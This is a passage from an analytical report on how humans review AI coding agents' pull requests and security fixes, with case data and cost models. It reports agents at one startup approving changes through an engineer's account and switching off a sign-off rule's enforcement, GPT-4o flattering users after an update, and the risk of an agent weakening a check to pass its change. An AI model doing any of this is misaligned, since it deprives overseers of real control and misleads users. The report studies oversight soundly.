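The data suggest that many experienced users still supervise the agent in some way, but they don't show how many mistakes those users catch. The tester study covered only prompts, so measuring this would require planting a flaw in a session with the prompts turned off and checking whether the user interrupted in time.

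*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Much of their oversight therefore happened before there was any code to approve, which fits the high rejection rate for plans. But in what the paper calls "efficient, not perfect, oversight", they also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

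A third possibility is that people keep watching but get worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. In the four-probability model, this would lower *d*, the chance of finding a flaw after looking. The paper is a position paper that draws heavily on research into other kinds of work, so it makes the risk plausible for code review but does not measure it.

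### How much review agents' pull requests get

Ehsani and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of these pull requests had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

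These shares cover all the pull requests, including the roughly 28.5% that had not merged. Even if no human had taken part in any of the unmerged ones, more than three quarters of the merged ones would have gone in without any visible sign of human review.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 58% of the merged pull requests in the same dataset were merged within six minutes. Pull requests that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

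Someone may have read the code even if it was merged quickly. Three of the five agents in the dataset open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them, and that developer may have read the code as the agent wrote it. People can also read a change and merge it without commenting. But if the only person who reads the code is the one who instructed the agent, nobody gives a second opinion on the instructions or the code.

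Reviewers seem to neglect agents' changes no more often than people's. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as requests to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's changes. Counting every human comment as review would therefore overstate how much people evaluate agents' code.

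Russo did find that, in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as people's. Differences between projects accounted for about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to merge or close, after allowing for the agent, the type of change and other measured factors. An average across GitHub is therefore a poor guide to how any particular team reviews.

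AI developers' own open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of the gap. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

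In a sample of 3,109 pull requests described in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), those reviewed only by AI tools were merged less often than those reviewed only by people (45% compared with 68%) and abandoned more often (35% compared with 22%). Human reviewers may have chosen the more promising changes to begin with. But some of the difference probably arises because an AI tool can comment on a change without anyone taking responsibility for merging it, so the change stalls.

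### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence from inside a company comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

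Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed considerably:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's staff commented on about two thirds more pull requests in total than before. But the volume of pull requests tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review grew about ninefold.

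The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. He et al. call the approvals without comment "silent approvals", but they are explicit, because the reviewer still had to click yes. Reviewers may have read some of these changes carefully. AI tools may also have pointed out the minor problems that reviewers used to mention, leaving them less to write.

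The neglect is more likely due to the volume of changes than to the AI label, which doesn't seem to have caused the neglect on GitHub either. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, AI-authored changes were about equally likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took increasingly long during 2025, peaking at about 66 hours or more. Times fell in early 2026, mainly because fewer changes got a full human review. Among those that did, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

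### What reverts fail to measure

Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems.

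A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. If the shop discovered the double discount after two months and added a line of code to stop it, customers would have received the extra discount all that time, but the revert rate would be unchanged. The revert rate also counts a misplaced button the same as a leak of customer data.

Reduced review can make its effects harder to detect, because people who haven't read the code may take longer to find the cause of a fault. Suppose a team approves 1,000 changes, 20 of them flawed, and later finds and reverts ten of the flawed ones, a revert rate of 1%. The team then doubles its output to 2,000 changes, reads less of the code and approves 60 flawed changes. If it finds and reverts only 20 of these, the revert rate is still 1%, but the number of flawed changes left in the product has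 risen from ten to 40.

These numbers are invented, and nothing in the study shows that this happened at the company. A better test would be to have experts look for flaws in a random sample of merged changes, some reviewed by people and some not.

### How volume turns approval into rubber-stamping

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Developers were asked to compare their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted coding:

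| Compared with before | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
| Authors who can't explain their changes | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

One interviewee said that people in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review." Another described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

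These are self-reports from one company, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable responses. People who are frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. Still, the answers fit what He and colleagues measured at a different company.

The four-probability model shows why volume matters so much. The survey's median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Suppose the shop's engineer has eight hours and needs 20 minutes per change, so she can read 24 changes a week. She finds half the flaws in the changes she reads and, under approval by silence, reports 80% of those she finds. The agents then double their output to 48 changes a week.

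| Changes a week | Rule and response | Flawed changes passed | Sound changes stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Explicit approval, reads all | 50% | 0% |
| 24 | Approval by silence, reads all | 60% | 0% |
| 48 | Explicit approval, reads half, leaves the rest waiting | 25% | 50% |
| 48 | Explicit approval, reads half, approves the rest unread | 75% | 0% |
| 48 | Approval by silence, reads half | 80% | 0% |

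Leaving the unread changes waiting is safest, but it holds up half of her colleagues' good work, and they will complain. If she approves everything she hasn't read, explicit approval lets through more flaws than approval by silence did at the original volume. She could spend 10 minutes on each change instead of 20, but she would probably find fewer of the flaws in each.

Some companies merge far more changes than people can read. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that it merges more than 30,000 changes a day. Reading 30,000 changes a day at ten minutes each would take 625 people working eight-hour days.

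Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI review tools and having less trouble keeping up with reviews. Developers who used the tools reported slightly more trouble, possibly because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try them. Even so, most of the developers who answered the survey's questions about the tools said they had made their own reviews better and faster.

### Sign-off rules and approvals that nobody gave

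Organizations disagree about whether to require human approval. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from the Linux distribution Debian and the software security nonprofit OWASP require human review of every pull request, while the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Amazon reportedly introduced a sign-off rule in March 2026.

A sign-off rule ensures that each change has a recorded approval, but not that a person decided to approve it. Manji documents this problem at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where he is the technical lead. Until late September 2026, the company let administrators merge changes without approval. It then began enforcing a rule that someone other than the author must approve each change, partly to show security auditors who had approved what.

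From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main version of the product, excluding routine updates by bots, had the required approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Agents submitted every approval from his account after the company began enforcing the rule. For some, he had made the decision himself, and for others, he told agents to review the change critically and left the decision to them. He kept no record of which were which, and GitHub logged them all as ordinary approvals by him.

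For most of these approvals, the agent ran a script that approved the change only if all the tests had passed. When Manji had not made the decision himself, the approval was based only on the tests and another AI's review. During the first days of the new rule, agents also switched off its enforcement for individual merges. The company has only three engineers, and few other companies are likely to have published such a frank account, so it is hard to know how common this is. It may become more common, since GitHub now lets its AI reviewer, Copilot, give approvals that count toward the number a project requires.

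The two other engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed code. The shop's engineer could do something similar if she knew how customers share discount codes.

### Approval by silence without the name

Many software teams approve AI-written code by silence, though few would say so. A developer who turns off permission prompts approves each action by not interrupting it. If a project merges changes when the tests pass, without requiring a reviewer, its maintainers approve those changes by not stopping the merge. When an agent approves changes through a manager's account, the manager's only remaining role is to object.

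These arrangements lack most of the safeguards of older forms of approval by silence. AUTOSEL and lazy consensus both give people notice and several days to object. A project that merges automatically may notify nobody in particular, and the time to object depends on how long the tests take to run, not on how long a person needs to read the change. Under the conditions Azaria describes for states, this silence would not count as acceptance, because nobody had a reasonable time to react.

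The risk is lower if people must approve each release separately, as at Apache. At Bashi AI, anything that enters the production branch goes live automatically, so a flaw that gets past approval reaches customers at once.

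## Safety fixes, where waiting also does harm

Holding a change back for review usually keeps customers safe, but if the change closes a security hole, they stay at risk while it waits. This makes urgent fixes the strongest case for approval by silence. An objection window at least ends on a known date, whereas the wait for a maintainer's approval can be open-ended. One security fix for KVM waited 50 days.

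### Weighing a bad fix against a late one

A simple rule compares the two risks. Release the fix now if

*p* × *L* < *w* × *t*

where *p* is the chance that the fix is bad, *L* is the loss that a bad fix would cause, *w* is the expected harm from each day of waiting, and *t* is the expected delay in days.

Suppose attackers could use a hole in the online shop to steal customers' addresses, at an expected cost of $2,000 a day. A coding agent writes a fix that has a 5% chance of breaking the checkout. A broken checkout would cost $50,000 a day and take two days to repair, so *L* is $100,000. The expected loss from releasing the fix is 5% of that, or $5,000, the same as from leaving the hole open for two and a half days. The shop should therefore wait for the engineer if she gets back from holiday tomorrow, but release the fix without her if she gets back in two weeks.

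The rule overstates how long the shop should wait, though, because it assumes that she would catch every bad fix. If she catches only a fraction *c* of them, waiting for her prevents a loss of *p* × *c* × *L*. If *c* is one half, her review is worth $2,500, and the shop should wait at most a day and a quarter for it.

The shop could also use a *staged release*, giving the fix to a few customers first and extending it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Suppose it starts with 10% of customers for half a day and would notice 80% of breakages in that time. Attackers can still get in through the unfixed 90%, so the risk of attack during that half day is the same as if the shop had waited. Alternatively, the shop could release the fix to everyone but be ready to restore the old version within two hours.

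| What the shop does | Harm from waiting | Expected loss from a bad fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 14 days for the engineer | $28,000 | $2,500 | $30,500 |
| Waits out a three-day objection window | $6,000 | $3,800 | $9,800 |
| Releases to everyone now | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Waits one day for the engineer | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| Releases in stages | $1,000 | $1,125 | $2,125 |
| Releases to everyone, can reverse in two hours | $0 | about $210 | about $210 |

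The second row uses the reviewer from the first example of the four-probability model, who lets 76% of flawed changes pass without objecting. In this invented case, the objection window does about a third as much harm as waiting two weeks for explicit approval, but nearly twice as much as releasing the fix immediately, because it leaves the original problem unfixed for three days and stops only about one bad fix in four.

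Quick reversal looks best in the table, but the table omits the cost of reopening the hole when the old version is restored. If a second fix took two weeks, that would add 5% of $28,000, or $1,400, and reversal would still be the cheapest option. The bigger assumption is that somebody notices the problem at once and that reversing the fix undoes the damage.

The daily harm, *w*, is the hardest number to estimate, and it can change suddenly. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a flaw that an OpenAI model found in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched the flaw two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which security researchers demonstrate attacks. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, which suggests that several teams had been relying on the flaw. A three-day wait for objections would have delayed the patch until after the contest began.

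Publishing a fix can also raise *w*, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out where the hole was. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its effort to find flaws in important software, the industry's convention is to withhold details for around 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to install it. A public objection window instead shows attackers the hole for three days before the project closes it. A team that wants to use approval by silence for a security fix should send the notice privately to people it trusts, though this leaves fewer people to object.

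The person who decides that a fix is urgent is often the one who wants it released, as with "routine" government rules, and a generous guess at *w* can justify skipping almost any review.

### How many AI-written fixes get in

The US defense research agency DARPA ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, calls it the largest so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The organizers planted flaws in the programs, so they knew what the systems should find. In the final, the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency ARPA-H.

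DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 planted flaws, so the systems patched 61% of them. Patches took 45 minutes on average. DARPA has also published higher rates, 86% found and 68% patched, which match a total of 63, the number of challenges in the final.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for such flaws, all in Java programs. They wrote none for the six real flaws in C programs, one of which the maintainers had meanwhile found and patched themselves. No person approved the patches during the contest, but the real flaws then went to the projects' maintainers in the usual way.

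Google involved people earlier in the process. Its agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to a company statement quoted in TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so each fix needed approval from both Google and the project. We can't tell how good CodeMender's unreviewed work was without knowing how many patches Google's researchers discarded or maintainers rejected.

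CodeMender also rewrites code to prevent whole classes of flaws. SecurityBrief UK reported that, according to Google, CodeMender's annotations to parts of the image library libwebp would have made a flaw once used to attack iPhones unexploitable in those parts. This preventive work is valuable, but it fixes no known vulnerability, so *w* is low and there is little reason to rush it past a reviewer.

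Anthropic's figures are much larger, but they are for vulnerabilities, not AI-written patches. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its Claude models had found in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports. To Anthropic's knowledge, they had patched 629 of the vulnerabilities, or 12%.

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, comes closest to measuring whether maintainers accept AI-assisted patches. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws and write fixes, and they review every finding before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers decide what to merge. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 merged patches at the launch in June. A later, undated count in the company's *From the maintainers* lists 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472 (70%)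 and 207 were still open.

| Program | Proposed or reported | Merged or fixed | Still open | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, real flaws | 11 patches | unclear | unclear | Maintainers |
| CodeMender, October 2025 | unclear | 72 patches | unclear | Google's researchers, then maintainers |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 5,087 flaws | 629 flaws | 4,458 flaws | Outside security firms for some reports, then maintainers |
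| Patch the Planet, undated | 679 patches | 472 patches | 207 patches | Trail of Bits, then maintainers |

The 70% figure for Patch the Planet may be too high. The merged and open patches add up to the total, so either maintainers have rejected no patches or the total excludes rejected ones. A merged patch may also differ from the one the engineers sent. One maintainer praised the patches but said they had needed minor tweaks.

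### Would silence speed up the fixes?

Maintainers had not responded to 1,452 (29%) of Anthropic's reports, which is probably the largest documented case of silence holding up security fixes. By May 2026 several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, so the silence should not be read as indifference. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

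The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the figures, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws by then, of which maintainers had patched 75 (14%). It explained that most of the reports were recent, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation is weaker now, since the share patched among flaws of all severities was still only 12% in November. But new reports had kept arriving, so many of the reports counted in November were recent too.

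Some of the 5,087 reports may also be mistaken. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without that check. In November it lowered three of its totals, mainly because many findings had turned out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. A maintainer who ignores a report may be avoiding wasted work on a flaw that does not exist or that somebody has already reported.

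Approval by silence would do little for most of this backlog, because there is no patch to approve. In Patch the Planet's count, 207 patches were waiting for a maintainer, and another 1,376 confirmed issues were waiting for someone to write a patch. Merging every open patch would still leave 87% of the unfinished work. The 207 patches may not all be neglected either, since some maintainers may be testing them.

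Part of the delay comes before maintainers hear of a flaw. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws than they have had capacity to report. A deadline for maintainers would not reduce this backlog of unreported flaws, and faster reporting would add to the maintainers' own backlog.

Companies that repair their own code patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool to business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough because the two groups probably also faced different kinds of flaws.

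A company that runs its own service can also limit the damage from a bad patch more easily. The online shop can give a fix to a tenth of its customers and withdraw it in two hours. The maintainers of a library can publish a corrected version, but they cannot remove the bad one from every product that already includes it. In the formula, *L* is larger for them, so they have good reason to be slower. Merging a patch quickly also reduces *w* less for a library, because users remain exposed until they install the new version.

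### The GPT-4o update

Fixes to AI models raise the same problem, and they are harder to review because nobody can read a model's weights to see what an update will do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail an update that went wrong after testers had doubts about it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too geared toward pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

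OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy. The company decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' unease, and released the update.

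OpenAI considered the testers' doubts and decided to go ahead, so this was not approval by silence. But the doubts, like an Apache developer's −0.5 vote, rested on a feeling and did not stop the change. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over the testers.

The formula also suggests that OpenAI should have waited. The update was an improvement, not a fix for a known danger, so another week of testing would have done little harm. When *w* is close to zero, even a vague suspicion justifies a delay.

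The trial with a small number of users was a form of staged release, but it did not help. A stage catches only the problems that someone measures. This one measured whether people liked the model, and sycophancy makes people like it more. A staged release would miss the shop's double discount for the same reason. Ten percent of customers would pay less than they should, none of them would complain, and sales might even rise. The chance of noticing the problem would be close to zero instead of the 80% in the table.

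Once the problem was clear, OpenAI acted quickly:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

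OpenAI's change to the model's instructions on Sunday night was a safety fix, and it made sense to act quickly. Users were already talking to the faulty model, so each day of waiting did harm, and OpenAI could change the instructions again if the new ones made things worse. The full reversal took longer because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Neither step could undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

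OpenAI promised to approve model behavior explicitly for each launch. Issues such as deception, hallucination and personality could then block a release, even if the numbers looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgment. The company also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release and to test for sycophancy.

The second half of that promise matters more than the first. OpenAI had already explicitly decided to release the April update, so requiring another approval would not have stopped it. But a tester's unease could now count as a reason to stop a release. Testers may often feel uneasy about good updates too, but a false alarm does little harm when the update repairs nothing urgent.

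OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. Without notice, people outside the company had no chance to object, although they probably could not have said much before using the model.

### When a proof can replace a reader

If nobody has time to review a fix, a machine can sometimes check it instead, most simply by running tests. For a security fix, the most useful test is an input that triggers the flaw in the old code and should no longer trigger it after the fix. In the AI Cyber Challenge, three of the 11 patches for real flaws came without such an input, so reviewers had no ready-made way to confirm that the patches worked.

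That test shows only that the fix closes the hole, and a fix can also break something else. Trail of Bits has published a tool that lets an agent look for such side effects. CodeMender uses a language model to judge whether the rest of the program behaves as before. These checks are useful, but a language model can be wrong, and ordinary tests cover only the cases someone thought to include.

*Formal verification* goes further by proving that a program has a property for every input within a stated range. A small program called a proof checker then checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

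Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how far this approach has come. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The method, as described in OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), started from the libraries' existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes:

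1. An automatic process turned each fuzz test into a precise statement that the program does not fail.
2. Claude wrote a proof that the statement holds for any input of up to 64 MB, not just the inputs someone had tried.
3. Where the statement was false because the program had a bug, Claude could find the bug and prepare a fix.

Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, more than any team of reviewers could read, but a proof checker replaces the human attention they would otherwise need. The checker is also unaffected by the fatigue, haste or excessive trust in the agent that may affect a person checking a fix for memory errors.

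However, the guarantee is narrow. The proofs cover 239 test entry points, for inputs under the size limit, in a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled test programs exit normally, without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks. Most phones and servers use other chips, so they run different compiled code. A program can also meet all these conditions and still do the wrong thing.

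The double discount is an example, since the shop's code runs without crashing but charges too little. Programmers call this a *logic bug*, meaning that the software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that these bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

To catch the double discount with a proof, someone would first have to write down the rule that no customer may use the same code more than once. They would also have to decide whether a refund makes the code usable again, and whether two accounts at one address count as one customer. A proof checker can't settle these questions, and a proof based on the wrong answer would be valid but useless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof covers only its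 own model and specification. As proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that verified systems can still have bugs.

Sometimes a good specification already exists. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. That standard had already settled most questions about what the program should do, but rules such as a shop's discount policy are rarely worked out so carefully.

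Even a partial proof can change the decision about waiting. In the earlier example, the fix had a 5% chance of breaking the checkout. If half of that risk comes from crashes that a proof could rule out, the proof lowers the chance of a bad fix to 2.5% and the value of the engineer's review from $2,500 to $1,250. Waiting a day for her still costs $2,000, so the shop should no longer wait for her review and should release the fix immediately. When she returns, she can skip checking for those crashes and look for mistakes like the double discount.

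If she then writes the discount rule as a formal statement, a machine can check every later change against it, however many the agents produce. A person would still have to approve any change to the rule, because an agent that could edit both the code and the rule might weaken the rule to get its change through.

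## What the cases share and which review designs fit which changes

Few changes will come with a complete proof, so teams still have to decide who reviews the rest and what happens if no reviewer responds. The differences between the cases so far help with that decision.

### The eight cases side by side

| Case | Proposals to review | Who reviews | Reviewers' stake | Cost of objecting | Reversibility | Evidence of neglect |
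|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN silence procedure, 2020 | About 3 texts a week for 193 missions | All members | High, since texts affect their own governments | One letter, with a risk of public criticism | Needs a new decision | Little: states broke at least five silences |
| Government rules | About 24 a week in Britain in 1999–2000 | Any MP or peer; in the US, anyone | Varies | High in Britain, low in the US | Slow | Ambiguous: MPs voted on 0.4% |
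| Apache web server | About 9 commits a day | Anyone on the mailing list | They work on the code | A technical reason | Easy before a release | Ambiguous: 92% of commits drew no reply |
| AUTOSEL | 85 patches in one batch, spread over many maintainers | Named people and mailing lists | They look after the code, but often not its older versions | One email, which may have no effect | Easy before a release | Some: few replies, and one objection that failed |
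| Veto-window experiments | 15 images, or 7 to 13 unexpected events, per session | One operator | A prize at most | A click within seconds | None once a weapon fires | Little under light load, more errors under heavy load |
| Explicit-approval experiments | Usually 50 items or fewer | One person | Usually small | A different answer | Not applicable | Strong: people accepted many wrong answers |
| Coding agents | 44 pull requests a month per developer at one company | A named person, or nobody | Often low for a colleague's change | A comment, under pressure to be quick | Usually easy, except for leaks and lost money | Strong: the share with human review fell from 89% to 68% |
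| Safety fixes | 5,087 reports for 680 projects | The maintainers | High, but many are volunteers | Time to investigate | Easy for an online service, hard for a library | Mixed: 29% of reports drew no response, partly because of overload |

Reviewers paid the most attention when they had few proposals to read, had a stake in the result and could object effectively. The UN's members met all three conditions in 2020. Review weakened as the number of proposals per person grew, most clearly at the company that doubled its output.

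Naming a reviewer helps but doesn't ensure that this person reviews the change. Meta's changes got through review sooner when they had a named reviewer, but at Bashi AI, agents approved changes through a named engineer's account. Reversibility seems to have little effect on how carefully people read changes; it mainly determines how much harm results from careless reading.

These cases aren't a random sample. Most are known because somebody kept public records or complained. For example, Biggers documented AUTOSEL's mistake, and Manji documented Bashi AI's automated approvals. Processes that work or fail without drawing attention leave little evidence to study.

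The table also can't show which difference matters most, because the cases differ in several features at once. The UN, for example, differs from a software company in almost every column. The experiments are better evidence on single features, particularly workload.

### A week with 200 changes

The four-probability model can show how overload affects a queue. Suppose coding agents send the online shop's engineer 200 changes a week, ten of which (5%) contain a flaw. She finds half the flaws in the changes she reads and, under approval by silence, reports 80% of those she finds.

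In an ordinary week the reviewer reads 60% of the changes. If the rule requires her approval, she also approves half of those she hasn't read. In an overloaded week she reads only 20% and approves 90% of the rest.

The shop could also split the queue, requiring her approval for the riskiest 50 changes and letting the other 150 merge unless she objects. Suppose those 50 contain six of the ten flaws and she reads them first.

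| Week | Rule | Flawed changes passed, of 10 | Sound changes stalled, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Approval by silence | 7.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Explicit approval | 5.0 | 38 |
| Ordinary | Explicit approval for the riskiest quarter | 6.3 | 0 |
| Overloaded | Approval by silence | 9.2 | 0 |
| Overloaded | Explicit approval | 8.2 | 15 |
| Overloaded | Explicit approval for the riskiest quarter | 7.5 | 1 |

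Overload cuts the advantage of explicit approval from 2.6 flaws a week to one. Splitting the queue then works better than either rule alone, because the reviewer can concentrate on the riskiest changes. She can read only 40 changes, and she finds 2.4 flaws if she takes them all from the riskiest 50, compared with one if she spreads them across the whole queue.

In the ordinary week, the split lets through 1.3 more flaws than requiring explicit approval for every change. But explicit approval stops two of its five flaws only because the reviewer never got to them, and it also holds up 38 sound changes that she never got to. If a flaw in the riskiest quarter of changes does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, the two rules let through almost the same total harm.

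In the overloaded week, the split lets through fewer flaws than explicit approval for everything only if the quarter of changes sorted as riskiest contains at least 43% of the flaws. A random quarter would contain 25%. The shop could sort changes by what they affect, such as payments, personal data or access rights. This is a better guide to how much harm a flaw would do than to where the flaws are, but it at least directs her attention to the changes where a flaw would do the most harm.

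### Requiring an answer

Explicit approval by a named person is the best choice for changes that could do serious harm, if the queue is short enough for that person to read. The experiments show that approvers still miss errors, and the queue example shows that the benefit shrinks quickly when they approve work unread.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits from the approval, which at the shop would rule out the colleague who gave the agent its task. They also recommend that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. They have not tested either proposal.

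For the most dangerous changes, a team might want two approvers. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes two ways to arrange this. One person can check the other's decision, or both can judge separately, without knowing what the other decided. Judging separately seems better for AI-written code, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved a change has less reason to look hard. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes experiments in which working together did not help people search for rare targets.

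A weaker requirement is an *acknowledgement*, where the change takes effect without a yes, but only after the reviewer confirms that she has seen it. No study seems to have compared this with ordinary approval by silence. An acknowledgement would keep a change from taking effect when nobody has opened the email about it, but people who accept 97% of permission prompts would probably click "seen" just as readily.

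An acknowledgement is more useful if it offers a choice of answers, such as "read it, no objection", "haven't read it" and "need more time". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, similar choices over certain additions that the European Commission makes to the AI Act. The additions take effect unless either body objects within three months. They can take effect sooner if both say they won't object, and either can extend the period by another three months.

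A software team could copy this on a shorter timescale. A change would merge as soon as the reviewer said she had no objection, wait out the full window if she said nothing, and wait longer if she asked for more time. Colleagues who wanted a change merged quickly would then have a reason to get her to read it, but also a reason to pester her to clear it quickly, so the team would still need to check whether she was reading.

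### Quorums, pauses and caps

A *quorum* here means that several responsible people must approve a proposal before the objection window opens. The Rust project works this way, although the only evidence that requiring sign-off makes people read proposals is project members' own impression. For AI proposals, a quorum would give reviewers some of the discussion that diplomats have before a silence period, which reviewers of an agent's work usually lack.

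Having two or three engineers approve every change takes too much time when there are 200 code changes a week. A team could have them approve the agent's plan instead, which people may find easier to judge. Once they had approved a plan to rewrite the discount system, for example, the routine changes that followed could get a lighter review. While carrying out the plan, the agent could still introduce a bug that applies a discount twice, so changes to payment code would need their own approval.

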